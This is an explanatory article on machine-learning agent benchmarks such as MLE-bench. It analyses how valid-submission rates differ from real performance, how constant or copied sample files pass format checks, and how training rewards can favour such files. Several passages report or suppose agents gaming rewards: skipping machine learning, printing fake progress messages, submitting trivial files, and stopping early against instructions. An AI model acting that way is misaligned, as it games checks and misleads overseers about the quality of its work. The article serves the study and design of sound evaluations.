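# Valid submissions and good performance in machine-learning agent benchmarks

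## What the agent hands in and how it is graded

A machine-learning agent benchmark is a test in which an AI agent must write and run code that trains a model, then hand in the result for grading. The agent is a language model inside a program that lets it execute commands. It usually hands in a submission file, a CSV with one prediction per row. It matters both whether the grader can score the file at all and how good the score is. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024), which consists of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, reports both.

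One of the 75 tasks asks for the strength of the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms in a molecule. Suppose that two agents attempt it. One trains a model on the structure of the molecules and writes down its predictions. The other writes 0.0 in every row, which is also what the example file in the task description shows. Both files have the right header, the right identifiers and a number wherever the grader expects one, so both pass the format check. Both also get a score. The metric for this task is

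$$\text{score}=\frac{\log e_1+\log e_2+\dots+\log e_T}{T}$$

where $T$ is the number of interaction types and $e_t$ is the average distance between the predicted and the true value over all atom pairs of type $t$. Lower is better, and perfect predictions score about −20.7. With a prediction of 0 everywhere, each $e_t$ is simply the mean size of the true values of that type, and the formula returns an ordinary number. A benchmark that counted only gradable files would give the two agents the same credit.

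### Kaggle and its two leaderboards

Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded Kaggle in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017, according to *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), a history of the site that has not been peer reviewed. In a Kaggle competition, an organiser publishes a dataset, a prediction problem, a metric and a deadline, and people compete for medals, reputation and often prize money.

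The organiser splits the data in two. The training data contain both the inputs and the right answers, called labels. For the test data, competitors get only the inputs and must predict the labels. The organiser withholds these labels because a program can memorise any answers it has seen, so its score on them would be a poor measure of how it performs on new cases. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on how to keep competition rankings accurate, describe a valid submission as "simply a list of labels", one for each test case, and add that the list does not specify how anyone obtained the labels. Their concern was statistical, since an organiser who has only the list cannot check the model by retraining it on different data. But because the list is all that is required, the file of zeros also counts as a valid submission.

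Competitors want to know how they are doing before the deadline, which creates a second problem because every score that Kaggle reports reveals a little about the hidden labels. Suppose that $k$ sets of predictions exist before anyone sees a score, that the test set has $n$ independently drawn cases, and that errors are measured between 0 and 1. By a standard bound that Blum and Hardt cite, the chance that any of the $k$ test results is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 test cases, the chance that any result is off by more than 0.03 is at most about 3 in 100,000. The bound no longer applies once a competitor uses earlier scores to design each new submission. Submissions can then fit the quirks of the test set, making the reported scores less accurate measures of true performance.

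Kaggle divides the test set into two parts and scores every submission on both. It shows the results from one part on a public leaderboard during the competition. It withholds the results from the other until the deadline, when they become the private leaderboard and decide the final ranking. According to *Snooping on the leaderboard*, a section of a Packt handbook for Kaggle competitors, Kaggle usually divides the test set at random, or by date for time-series forecasting, and competitors cannot tell which rows belong to which part.

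The public and private rankings can differ a lot. In the M5 Forecasting competition, where the task was to predict daily sales at Walmart, many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by roughly 1.02 to 1.05 because this improved their public scores. This adjustment relied on sales rising in June, as they had in earlier years, but in June 2016 they did not. Bönisch and Losaria report that some teams from the public top 100 fell sharply, while other teams climbed by 1,000 to 5,000 places. This case is extreme, and across all competitions they put the average gap between a public and a private score at 5–10% of the range of public scores.

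Keeping the test data secret slows the leak of information about it but does not stop it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged a real risk of overfitting.

### The 75 competitions and their new test sets

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench* from a public list of 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They dropped the ones set up by ordinary users, because Kaggle vets those less strictly, and 586 remained. At least two machine-learning engineers screened each competition that made the final set. Winning a medal had to require modern machine-learning skills, the description had to be complete enough to work from, and the metric had to be computable on a local machine. The final product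 had to be a CSV file or a program that produces one, which is why an agent can hand in a single file after a whole day of work.

The authors then sorted the 75 by complexity, meaning their estimate of how long an experienced engineer would need today for a sensible solution, leaving out the time a computer spends on training:

| Complexity | Estimated working time | Competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | under 2 hours | 22 |
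| Medium | 2 to 10 hours | 38 |
| High | over 10 hours | 15 |

Seven further competitions form a development set, on which builders of agents can experiment without touching the 75.

Kaggle often keeps a competition's test set closed even after the deadline, so for most of these competitions Chan and colleagues made new test sets from the public training data, whose labels anyone can download. By a count of the paper's list, only four of the 75 competitions keep their original test set. Three involve insulting or toxic comments, and one involves sound recordings.

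The new test set is usually 10% of the training data, but some tasks needed a different rule. The New York taxi fare competition had 55 million training examples and 9,914 test examples. Taking 10% would have made the new test set hundreds of times larger than the original, so it has 9,914 examples instead. The Vesuvius Challenge, which involves detecting traces of ink in scans of ancient scrolls, had only three training samples. One of them became the new test set, so an agent has two samples to learn from where the human competitors had three, and its score depends on a single scroll fragment.

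The agent's score and the human scores mostly come from different test data, which affects every comparison between them. As a safeguard, Chan and colleagues checked that the example submission file scores similarly on the old and new test sets. They expect scores to be comparable, "especially on average", which is a weaker claim than comparability on each task. In slides for ICLR 2025, they said more bluntly that the comparison with human baselines is not like for like.

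### One run from start to finish

A run begins in a container, an isolated software environment that holds the task description, the data and a set of common Python packages. The description comes from the competition's web pages. Every task also has the same page of general instructions, which require the agent to train a model, run it on the test set and save the predictions under a fixed file name. The attempt fails if this file is missing at the end. The instructions also forbid the agent to label the test cases by hand or look at other people's solutions.

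The agent then has up to 24 hours on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one graphics card. It works through a scaffold, the program around the language model that runs its code, shows it the output and lets it try again. Chan and colleagues tested three scaffolds. AIDE is built for Kaggle competitions and searches through a tree of candidate solutions. MLAB and OpenHands are general-purpose scaffolds that give the model a set of tools and let it plan its own approach. AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until the 24 hours ran out or it reached a cap on the number of attempts, while runs with MLAB and OpenHands tended to end early, some within minutes.

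Scaffolds also affect whether an agent produces a gradable file at all. A modified version of AIDE treats any solution without a submission file as buggy, and considers the file's validity as well as performance when picking its best attempt. The share of runs that end with a valid submission therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. Changing either may raise or lower that share for reasons that have little to do with machine learning.

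During the run, the agent can check whether its file is valid as often as it likes by sending it to a local validation server. The server tests the file with the grading code and returns a confirmation or an error message, but no score. Human competitors on Kaggle could typically make up to five submissions a day and received a public score for each. Without such scores, the agent must estimate the quality of its model from the training data alone, but it also cannot tune its predictions to a leaderboard as the M5 teams did. Chan and colleagues found that agents did not always use the server, although the prompt encouraged them to.

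After the run, a grading script written for that competition compares the predictions in the submission file with the hidden labels and computes the competition's metric. It produces one score, or none if it cannot score the file. Raw scores from different competitions do not combine into an overall result, because each competition has its own metric. Some metrics rise as predictions improve, others fall, and their ranges differ.

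The last step compares the agent's score with a copy of the private leaderboard, saved between May and August 2024, so that results from different competitions can be compared. The benchmark uses the private leaderboard because its developers found that Kaggle submissions sometimes overfit to the public one. A short function in the benchmark's code, `rank_score()`, determines whether low or high scores are better, looks up the scores at certain positions on the leaderboard, and checks whether the agent's score reaches them. It does not add the agent to the leaderboard.

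This procedure does not check how the agent produced its predictions. The benchmark has two separate tools for that. One uses a language model to check the agent's logs and code for broken rules, including writing a submission file by hand without a model. The other compares the agent's code with popular public notebooks from the same competition. In the paper's experiments, both tools were run only on medal-winning submissions, so neither would have examined a file of zeros that won no medal, although it would have counted as a valid submission.

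Language models behave differently from run to run, so one run per task is weak evidence of how well an agent performs. Chan and colleagues repeated most experiments with three seeds, meaning three separate runs of the same agent on each of the 75 competitions, or 225 runs in total. They used 16 and 36 seeds for two of their agents. Repetition takes a lot of computing time, since a single pass through all the competitions at 24 hours each uses 1,800 GPU-hours.

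### The reported outcomes

For each agent MLE-bench reports seven percentages. They come from yes-or-no questions about every run, and the questions get harder in a fixed order.

| Outcome | What must be true of the run |
|---|---|
| Submission made | The agent left a submission file |
| Valid submission | The grader can read and score that file |
| Above median | The score beats the median entry on the private leaderboard |
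| Any medal | The score reaches at least the bronze cut-off |
| Silver or gold | The score reaches at least the silver cut-off |
| Gold | The score reaches the gold cut-off |

A file that does not exist cannot be valid. A file that the grader cannot score has no number to set against the leaderboard, and the ranking function then answers "false" to every question about the median and the medals. The medal cut-offs all lie in the upper part of the leaderboard, with gold at the top, so a score good enough for gold is good enough for everything below it. For a set of runs this gives

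$$\text{made}\;\ge\;\text{valid}\;\ge\;\text{above median}\;\ge\;\text{any medal}\;\ge\;\text{gold}$$

as long as every percentage has all runs in its denominator. If 60% of runs end with a valid submission, at most 60% can win a medal. The inequality gives no help in the other direction, and an agent with a valid file in every run may have no medals at all.

The code records only the highest medal that a run earns, so a gold-medal run counts under gold and not under silver or bronze. The three published medal columns therefore add up to the any-medal column, the benchmark's headline figure. Other versions of the benchmark report fewer values. A port on a UK government project page, also titled *MLE-bench*, returns three yes-or-no values per run, including whether the submission was valid and whether it scored above the median.

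The ordering has one exception, which would occur if so many teams tied that the bronze cut-off equalled the median. A run with that score would earn a bronze medal, because matching a medal cut-off is enough, but it would not count as above median, because that requires a score strictly better than the median.

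## What a format check accepts

Before a grader can score a submission file, the file must pass a validity check, which compares it with the expected format. The file has to exist and open as a table. It needs the right columns and one row for each test case, with the identifiers from the test set. Each prediction must be of the right kind, such as a number between 0 and 1 if the task is to predict a probability.

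The validation server in MLE-bench, by Chan and colleagues, checks submissions with each competition's own grading code rather than a separate set of format rules, so the requirements can differ between competitions. An agent can fix errors one at a time until the file passes. The server's confirmation doesn't depend on how well the file would score, so a file of zeros gets the same confirmation as one that would win gold.

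*Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) sets format rules for submissions to its 15 medical prediction tasks. A file must have exactly the required columns and test-set identifiers, and no identifier may appear twice. Probabilities must be finite and lie between 0 and 1, and yes-or-no predictions must be 0 or 1. Some tasks require a survival curve, which gives a patient's chance of still being alive at a series of later dates. These curves must never rise, because a patient cannot be more likely to survive two years than one. Agents also receive a small program, `validate.py`, to test their files.

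Each check catches some mistakes and misses others:

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| File | A missing or unreadable file | A file left over from an earlier attempt |
| Columns | A missing or misspelt column | Predictions for the wrong class under the right heading |
| Rows and identifiers | Missing, extra or duplicate cases | Correct identifiers beside shuffled predictions |
| Values | Text, blanks, infinities, numbers out of range | Any constant within the range |

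Suppose an agent trains a good model but accidentally sorts the predictions before writing them next to the patient identifiers. The file passes the format check because every row has a valid identifier and a legal value, but the predictions are matched to the wrong patients.

A file can also pass a range check when its numbers are not the quantity the task requires. In some Auto-MD-bench runs, agents wrote averaged ranks where the task asked for probabilities, and the files passed. Ranks put patients in order of risk, but a rank of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of dying. These files made up only 14% of the valid experiments but accounted for 75% of the agents' excess calibration error over simple baseline models. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the event happens.

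Other rules concern how the agent produced its predictions, which cannot be determined from the file. In the three Auto-MD-bench tasks on sepsis, a prediction for a given hour may use only a patient's data up to that hour. To test this, Zhou, Zou and colleagues deleted the later part of each patient's record, reran the agents' code and compared the new alarms with the original ones. The result did not affect whether a run counted as valid.

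### Trivial files that pass

A degenerate submission is a valid file that uses nothing learned from the input features. The simplest is a copy of the sample submission, which already has the right columns and identifiers and usually contains placeholder values. An agent can also fill every row with a constant it chooses.

Other degenerate files use the training labels but ignore the inputs. If 95% of the training cases are negative, an agent can predict "negative" for every test case, or give every case a 0.05 probability of being positive. If the target is a quantity such as a price, the agent can write the training mean or median in every row, depending on the metric. On the training data, the mean has the lowest average squared error of any constant, and the median has the lowest average absolute error.

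Sometimes the sample submission already contains that constant. One Auto-MD-bench task is to predict whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The sample file, which the task description calls a "valid null", gives all of the roughly 20,000 test cases the same prediction, the share of positive training cases (about 11%). If about 11% of the test cases are also positive, a copy of this file is well calibrated, because its average prediction matches the actual rate, but it ranks no patient above any other. Two agent submissions ranked patients almost equally well but had calibration errors of 0.006 and 0.154. The copied file would probably be better calibrated than the second.

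An agent may submit a degenerate file without trying to exploit the check. One of the agents in Auto-MD-bench is instructed to save a valid file from a simple model before improving anything. This is sensible advice, since the agent will still have a valid file if it crashes later. But if an agent uses the sample submission as its fallback and runs out of time, the sample submission becomes its final answer.

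### One constant under four metrics

Whether a constant looks good depends on the metric. Take a test set of 1,000 rows, of which 50 are positive and 950 negative.

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. A file of all zeros gets the 950 negatives right and the 50 positives wrong, so its accuracy is 95%. The score is high because each row counts equally and almost all rows are negative.

F1 measures how well a file finds the positives:

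$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of positives correctly predicted, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of positives missed. The file of zeros has no true positives, so its F1 is 0. A file of ones marks all 50 positives correctly but has 950 false alarms, so its F1 is about 0.095. F1 does not count correctly predicted negatives, so the file of zeros gets no credit for the 950 it labels correctly.

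AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive case has a higher prediction than a random negative case, with ties counting as half. There are 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. If a submission predicts the same value for every case, all the pairs are ties and the AUC is 0.5, whatever the value is.

Log loss depends on the probability that the file assigned to what actually happened. It is the average of the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better and confident mistakes are expensive. For a constant $c$ on this test set,

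$$L(c)=-0.05\ln c-0.95\ln(1-c)$$

This gives a log loss of 0.693 for a constant prediction of 0.5 and 0.199 for a constant of 0.05, the class frequency. A constant of 0 would have infinite log loss, because it assigns zero probability to 50 events that occurred. Graders often avoid this by replacing 0 with a tiny number; $10^{-15}$ gives a log loss of 1.73.

For comparison, suppose that a trained model writes 0.6 in 70 rows, of which 30 are positive, and 0.02 in the other 930. A prediction above 0.5 counts as positive:

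| File | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in every row | 95% | 0 | 0.5 | 1.73 |
| 0.05 in every row | 95% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.199 |
| Trained model | 94% | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.149 |

The model finds 30 of the 50 positives but has lower accuracy than the file of zeros. It does better on the other three metrics, though on log loss it only slightly beats the file that predicts the class frequency for every row. That file scores 0.199, which someone who knew only that a perfect file scores 0 could easily mistake for the result of a good model.

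Trained models can also do worse than a constant. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) reports results for an MLE-bench competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a user preferred, or whether they tied. Assigning a probability of one third to each of the three outcomes gives a log loss of $\ln 3$, or about 1.099. With the AIDE scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.211 over its runs, GPT-4o 1.323 and Llama 3.1 405B 1.269, all worse than the constant prediction. A small model that Yang and colleagues trained for the task reached 1.081, only 0.018 better.

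### How the score changes the incentive

An agent that copies the sample submission every time might produce a valid file in 99% of runs and never win a medal. Another agent might train a model, sometimes crash or run out of time, and so produce a valid file in 80% of runs but win a medal in 30%.

| Agent | Valid submission | Any medal |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the sample file | 99% | 0% |
| Trains a model | 80% | 30% |

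On a completion score, which counts valid files, the copying agent wins by 19 percentage points. On a medal score it loses by 30. A benchmark could combine the two, giving valid files a weight $w$ and medals a weight $1-w$. The copying agent then comes first if

$$0.99\,w>0.80\,w+0.30\,(1-w)$$

which holds when $w$ is above about 0.61. For an agent that wins medals in only 5% of runs, the limit falls to about 0.21. The weaker the agent, the less weight on valid files it takes to make copying the better strategy.

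A completion rate can mislead people who read it as a measure of performance, but it does more harm when they use it to select agents. A developer who tests 50 versions of a prompt and keeps the one that produces the most valid files will tend to keep a cautious version. This can happen even if none of the versions tells the agent to copy the sample file, because avoiding difficult models is enough to raise the completion rate.

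### Rewards for valid output in training

Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection many times. A language model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a number called a reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. If the model happens to find a shortcut that gets a higher reward than doing the task as intended, it will come to use that shortcut more often.

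Rewarding valid output is still useful because a weak model may fail at every attempt, and if all failures earn the same reward, it has nothing to learn from. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on 12 MLE-bench competitions. One training run on photographs of diseased plants never produced a valid file.

Yang and colleagues set the reward at −10 for complete failure and added 0.1 for each sign of progress, such as loading the data. A valid file earned its actual score instead, usually between −1 and 1. To detect progress, a separate copy of the language model inserted print statements into the agent's code. They warn that an agent that writes its own print statements could learn to print "loaded data" without loading anything.

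Under this reward, an agent gains far more by going from failure to a valid file than by going from a constant prediction to a good model. In a competition scored by AUC, ignoring the small credits for progress, the copying agent from the example above would earn on average 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 10, or about 0.40. If the other agent's models reach an AUC of 0.9, it would earn on average 0.80 × 0.9 − 0.20 × 10 = −1.28. It would need to submit a valid file in more than 95% of runs to overtake the copying agent.

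Yang and colleagues found agents that took shortcuts, though they report none that submitted constants. One task asks for the phrase in a tweet that best supports a given sentiment, and the metric measures the word overlap between the predicted and the correct phrase. When the agent received no credit for progress, it settled on a program that implemented this metric and searched each test tweet for a phrase, using no machine learning. According to the authors, loading the training data often fails, so the agent can learn to do without it.

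On another task, predicting which requests for free pizza succeed, the agent settled on a simple logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. Slower programs scored better, but quick ones finished more often and so had more influence on training. Yang and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to attempts that ran longer.

With both changes, the small model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE on 8 of the 12 competitions. Its results are the best of 128 attempts after training, so they show that it could find good solutions but not how many other attempts were trivial. The authors had chosen competitions in which the untrained model produced at least one valid file in 128 attempts, which made constant failure less of a problem.

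Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used a reward with explicit steps. They trained three Qwen3 models on 848 small artificial tasks, each with its own thresholds for the median and the medals:

| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in the required format | up to 0.1 |
| Valid submission | 0.3 |
| Above median | 0.1 |
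| Bronze | 0.2 |
| Silver | 0.2 |
| Gold | 0.1 |

The rewards add up, so a gold-medal run can earn 1.0, while a run that copies the sample file can earn up to 0.4. In the earlier example, leaving aside the reward for reasoning format, the copying agent would average about 0.30. The other agent would average at least 0.33, because even a bronze medal adds 0.3 to the reward for validity. The copying agent would have the higher average if the other agent won bronze medals in fewer than 19% of runs and its remaining files fell below the median.

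The training method can make even a small reward for validity count heavily. It compares four attempts at the same task and computes

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four. Attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely. If three attempts earn 0 and one copied file earns 0.3, the copied file gets $A=\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. It would get the same value if it had earned 0.01, because dividing by $\sigma$ cancels the size of the reward. But if three attempts copy the file and the fourth wins bronze, the fourth gets 1.73 and the copies get −0.58. The method therefore favours copying only until the model starts to find something better.

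Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models on the 22 low-complexity competitions of MLE-bench. Converted from their percentages, some of the results were:

| Model | Valid files, of 22 | Medals, of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 15 | 3 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning | 14 | 5 |
| 8B, imitation, then reinforcement learning | 20 | 5 |
| 30B, untrained | 15 | 3 |
| 30B, reinforcement learning | 22 | 6 |
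| 30B, reward for format and gold only | 19 | 3 |

"Untrained" here means before this extra training, and "imitation" means that the model first learned from solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the 8B model, reinforcement learning alone brought two more medals and one fewer valid file. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning brought six more valid files and no more medals. These numbers are small, but they suggest that producing valid files and making good predictions are separate skills.

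After training, the 30B model produced a valid file in all 22 competitions and beat the median in 8, up from 4 before training, so it had not only learned to copy the sample file. The published rates do not show whether the other 14 files came from weak models or contained constant predictions.

The last row of the table comes from a comparison that removed the rewards for valid files and for the median, bronze and silver. The 30B model did worse on both counts without these rewards, but removing them together does not isolate the effect of rewarding validity. The 14B model produced 17 valid files with or without them.

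A reward with no explicit term for validity can also give credit to degenerate files. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) describes a reward that rescales each competition's score between a fixed worst and best value. For AUC these are 0 and 1, so a file with the same prediction in every row scores 0.5 and gets half the full reward. In a competition to identify which of three authors wrote a passage, the listed limits for log loss are 1.5 and 1.0. If the scale is linear, a file that assigns each author a probability of one third would get about 0.80. The limit of 1.0 may be a misprint, since perfect predictions have a log loss of 0, but with 0 as the best value the file would still get 0.27. The same system also rewards improvement over an earlier solution, and repeating a constant file gets no reward for improvement.

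Charging agents for time could make constants more attractive. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, subtract a cost for running time from the reward of each attempt:

$$\tilde r=r-\hat\rho\,\delta$$

Here $r$ is the original reward, $\delta$ is the running time and $\hat\rho$ is an estimate of how much reward a good strategy gets per unit of time. Suppose a constant file gets an AUC of 0.5 in 10 seconds, or 0.05 per second. At that rate, a model that trains for 10 minutes and reaches 0.9 would have 30 points subtracted from its reward. The risk of favoring the constant file is much smaller if the reward is a leaderboard percentile, because a constant usually ranks near the bottom. In Tian and Yang's experiments, the method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning within the same time budget by an average of 19.2% across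 20 of 22 MLE-bench competitions.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited the tasks they had trained a model on and found that some constant predictions earned high rewards. In some tasks, predicting the mean scored well because the reward scale started below the trivial baseline. Their remedy is to submit stub answers to each task and check that they score about zero, as when testing a benchmark with a null agent. For AUC, the scale must therefore start at 0.5. A developer can still add a separate reward for valid files early in training and reduce it once the model produces them reliably.

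## What completion rates have shown in practice

### One model in three scaffolds

The first MLE-bench results, from 2024, already showed how far apart completion and quality can be. Chan and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-4o, in AIDE, OpenHands and MLAB. The last column below is the any-medal rate divided by the valid submission rate, which gives the share of valid files that won a medal:

| Scaffold | File made | Valid submission | Above median | Any medal | Medals per valid file |
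|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 70.7% | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% | 16% |
| OpenHands | 59.1% | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% | 8% |
| MLAB | 65.6% | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 2% |

AIDE and OpenHands produced valid submissions at similar rates. The difference was 2.9 points, which is less than its standard error (about 3.4). But AIDE won medals about twice as often, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Compared with MLAB, AIDE had 24% more valid submissions and roughly eleven times as many medals, though MLAB's figure is based on only about two medals in 225 runs.

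One likely reason is that OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, against their instructions. An agent can get a valid file from the first simple model it trains, so stopping there doesn't lower its valid submission rate, though it probably lowers its medal rate. Even in AIDE, GPT-4o's any-medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours per competition instead of 24.

Early stopping probably isn't the whole explanation. AIDE also had the advantage of being designed for Kaggle competitions. MLAB often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

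Since only a valid file can win a medal, the any-medal rate is a product:

$$\text{any medal}=\text{valid}\times\text{medals per valid file}$$

The any-medal rate is the valid submission rate multiplied by the share of valid submissions that win a medal, so an improvement can be split into these two factors. AIDE's any-medal rate was 1.94 times as high with o1-preview (16.9%) as with GPT-4o. Its valid submission rate was 1.51 times as high (82.8%), and the share of valid submissions that won a medal was 1.29 times as high (20%). Completion therefore accounted for more of this gain than prediction quality did. The gap between AIDE and MLAB came mostly from the share of valid submissions that won a medal, which differed by a factor of 8.8, while completion differed by a factor of 1.24.

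### When both measures give the same ranking

Jing, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *DSBench*, measured completion and performance on 74 prediction tasks from Kaggle. Their Task Success Rate is the share of tasks on which the agent builds a model and produces a submission file without errors, within a fixed number of steps. Their performance score runs from 0 for a baseline to 100 for the best result in the competition. They tested language models in AutoGen, an open-source framework in which several agents work on a task by conversation, and in OpenAI's Code Interpreter. The last column divides performance by the success rate:

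| Agent | Task success | Performance | Performance per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, GPT-4 | 87.84% | 45.52 | 52 |
| AutoGen, GPT-4o | 71.62% | 34.74 | 49 |
| Code Interpreter, GPT-4 | 54.05% | 26.14 | 48 |
| Code Interpreter, GPT-4o | 44.59% | 19.87 | 45 |
| Code Interpreter, GPT-4o mini | 39.19% | 16.90 | 43 |
| AutoGen, GPT-4o mini | 22.97% | 11.24 | 49 |
| AutoGen, Llama 3 70B | 16.22% | 7.79 | 48 |
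| Code Interpreter, GPT-3.5 | 16.22% | 6.52 | 40 |
| AutoGen, GPT-3.5 | 8.11% | 6.02 | 74 |
| AutoGen, Llama 3 8B | 5.41% | 1.55 | 29 |

Apart from one tie, task success and performance rank the agents in the same order. This is weak evidence that completion is a good substitute for quality, because the performance score itself depends heavily on completion. It averages over all 74 competitions, and a missing file presumably counts as 0. In the last column, eight of the ten agents lie between 40 and 52, although their success rates run from 16% to 88%. Completion decided the ranking because it varied much more than quality did.

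The number of tasks completed and the performance score disagree most clearly for the two agents that use GPT-3.5. Code Interpreter completed 12 tasks and AutoGen only 6, but their performance scores are almost equal. Jing and colleagues conclude that the models built with Code Interpreter were worse. That may be right, but it is also possible that AutoGen's six tasks were easy.

The same comparison gives human competitors a success rate of 100% and a performance score of 65.02. The researchers took code that people had posted on Kaggle and left out whatever no longer ran, which reduced the comparison to 22 competitions, so the 100% does not measure human reliability. Some of the other figures also need caution. The overall success rate for AutoGen with GPT-4o is given as 71.62%, but a breakdown by year shows no period above 53.33%, and these figures cannot both be correct.

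### Agents that nearly always submit

Some later agents almost always produce a valid file. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The FM Agent*, report a valid submission rate of 96.89% on MLE-bench for a system from Baidu, which improves a population of candidate programs by repeated mutation and selection. They compare it with other agents from the benchmark's official results:

| Agent | Valid submission | Any medal | Medals per valid file |
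|---|---|---|---|
| FM Agent | 96.9% | 43.6% | 45% |
| InternAgent | 96.4% | 36.4% | 38% |
| ML-Master | 93.3% | 29.3% | 31% |
| Neo | 85.8% | 34.2% | 40% |
| AIDE, o1-preview | 82.8% | 16.9% | 20% |
| Operand ensemble | 55.1% | 39.6% | 72% |
| R&D-Agent | 53.3% | 35.1% | 66% |

The agents in the table rank differently on valid submissions than on medals. R&D-Agent's valid submission rate is 40 percentage points lower than ML-Master's, but its any-medal rate is 6 percentage points higher. The Operand ensemble ranked second on medals, although only 55% of its runs produced valid submissions. These agents use different language models, so the table compares whole systems rather than scaffolds alone.

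The last column makes an agent look better if it fails mainly on competitions where it would not have won a medal anyway. This may have happened with Operand. Its valid submission rate varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 14 points, while the standard error of its any-medal rate was only 3, so most of the valid submissions that appeared in only some runs probably did not win medals. R&D-Agent's valid submission rate was exactly 53.33%, or 40 of 75 competitions, in every run. Random crashes would not give the same rate every time, so the cause is probably systematic, but Li and colleagues do not explain it.

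The FM Agent paper presents the agent's 96.89% valid submission rate as evidence of broad competence, but InternAgent has almost the same rate and a lower medal rate. Over three runs of 75 competitions, FM Agent's rates correspond to 218 valid submissions and 98 medals, and InternAgent's would correspond to 217 and 82. Even taking FM Agent's medals at face value, 120 of its 218 valid submissions won no medal.

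*ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) built 20 tasks from medical imaging contests on the site Grand Challenge. It gave three agents, all using GPT-5, 24 hours for each task, along with a sample submission and a script for checking results. For 19 of the tasks, the agents had to submit prediction files, such as scans with the tumour marked, as well as a CSV file.

| Agent | Scored submissions, of 20 | At the 0th percentile | Mean percentile |
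|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Master | 20 | 13 | 4.53 |
| R&D-Agent | 19 | 10 | 12.15 |
| AIDE | 18 | 9 | 9.05 |

The grader could score 57 of the 60 submissions, or 95%, but 32 of these ranked at the 0th percentile. ML-Master was the only agent to complete every task, but it had the lowest mean percentile. The percentile scale is harsh because Kenia and colleagues compared the agents with at most the ten best human entries in each contest. An agent at the 0th percentile did worse than all of these entries on every metric, but it might have beaten weaker human entries outside that group.

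Some of the submissions were very poor, and eight had a raw score of 0.00 on the main metric for their task. For seven of these, the metric was Dice, which measures the overlap between the predicted and the true region, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The human reference scores on those tasks were between 0.78 and 0.92. A submission that marked no region at all would normally also score 0.

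Kenia and colleagues gave agents the winners' written reports for ten medical competitions from MLE-bench. The reports described the winning method but did not include the full code. Five of 30 runs failed with the reports, as many as without them, and scores rose in some cases and fell in others. In a competition that involved outlining regions in images, all three agents scored 0.000 even with the winner's report. The researchers conclude that the agents lacked the engineering skill to carry out a good plan.

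Kenia and colleagues also repeated four ReX-MLE tasks, giving the agents three days instead of one. The grader could score all 12 submissions both times, so the completion rate stayed at 100%. ML-Master's mean percentile on the four tasks rose from 0 to 14.5, R&D-Agent's rose from 25 to 33.25, and AIDE's fell from 16.5 to 6.25. Each agent ran only once per task, so chance may explain some of these changes, but the completion rate could not have risen with any improvement because it was already at its maximum.

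*NatureBench* (2026) uses a higher standard, the published state of the art on 90 problems from papers in Nature-family journals. The strongest agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, beat the published result by a set margin on 17.8% of tasks and matched it on 47.8%. An analysis of 900 runs from ten agents attributes 45.1% of failures to choosing the wrong method and 24.4% to too small a computing budget. An agent that chooses the wrong method can still submit a well-formed answer, so a format check would miss many of these failures.

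### Using the rate to diagnose failures

The valid submission rate is a poor basis for ranking strong agents, but it is still useful for finding faults. In the MLE-bench results from 2024, the failed runs fall into two groups, which one can separate by subtracting one column from the next:

| Agent | No file | Invalid file |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, GPT-4o | 29.3% | 15.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o | 40.9% | 7.1% |
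| MLAB, GPT-4o | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| AIDE, o1-preview | 1.6% | 15.6% |

These failures need different fixes. When OpenHands failed, it was mostly because it produced no file. Chan and colleagues found that agents ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which ended the run, and that they rarely considered how long their code would take. With o1-preview, AIDE almost always produced a file, but about one file in six was invalid, even though the agent could check its files with the validation server. A scaffold that required a successful check before the run ended might have prevented many of these invalid files.

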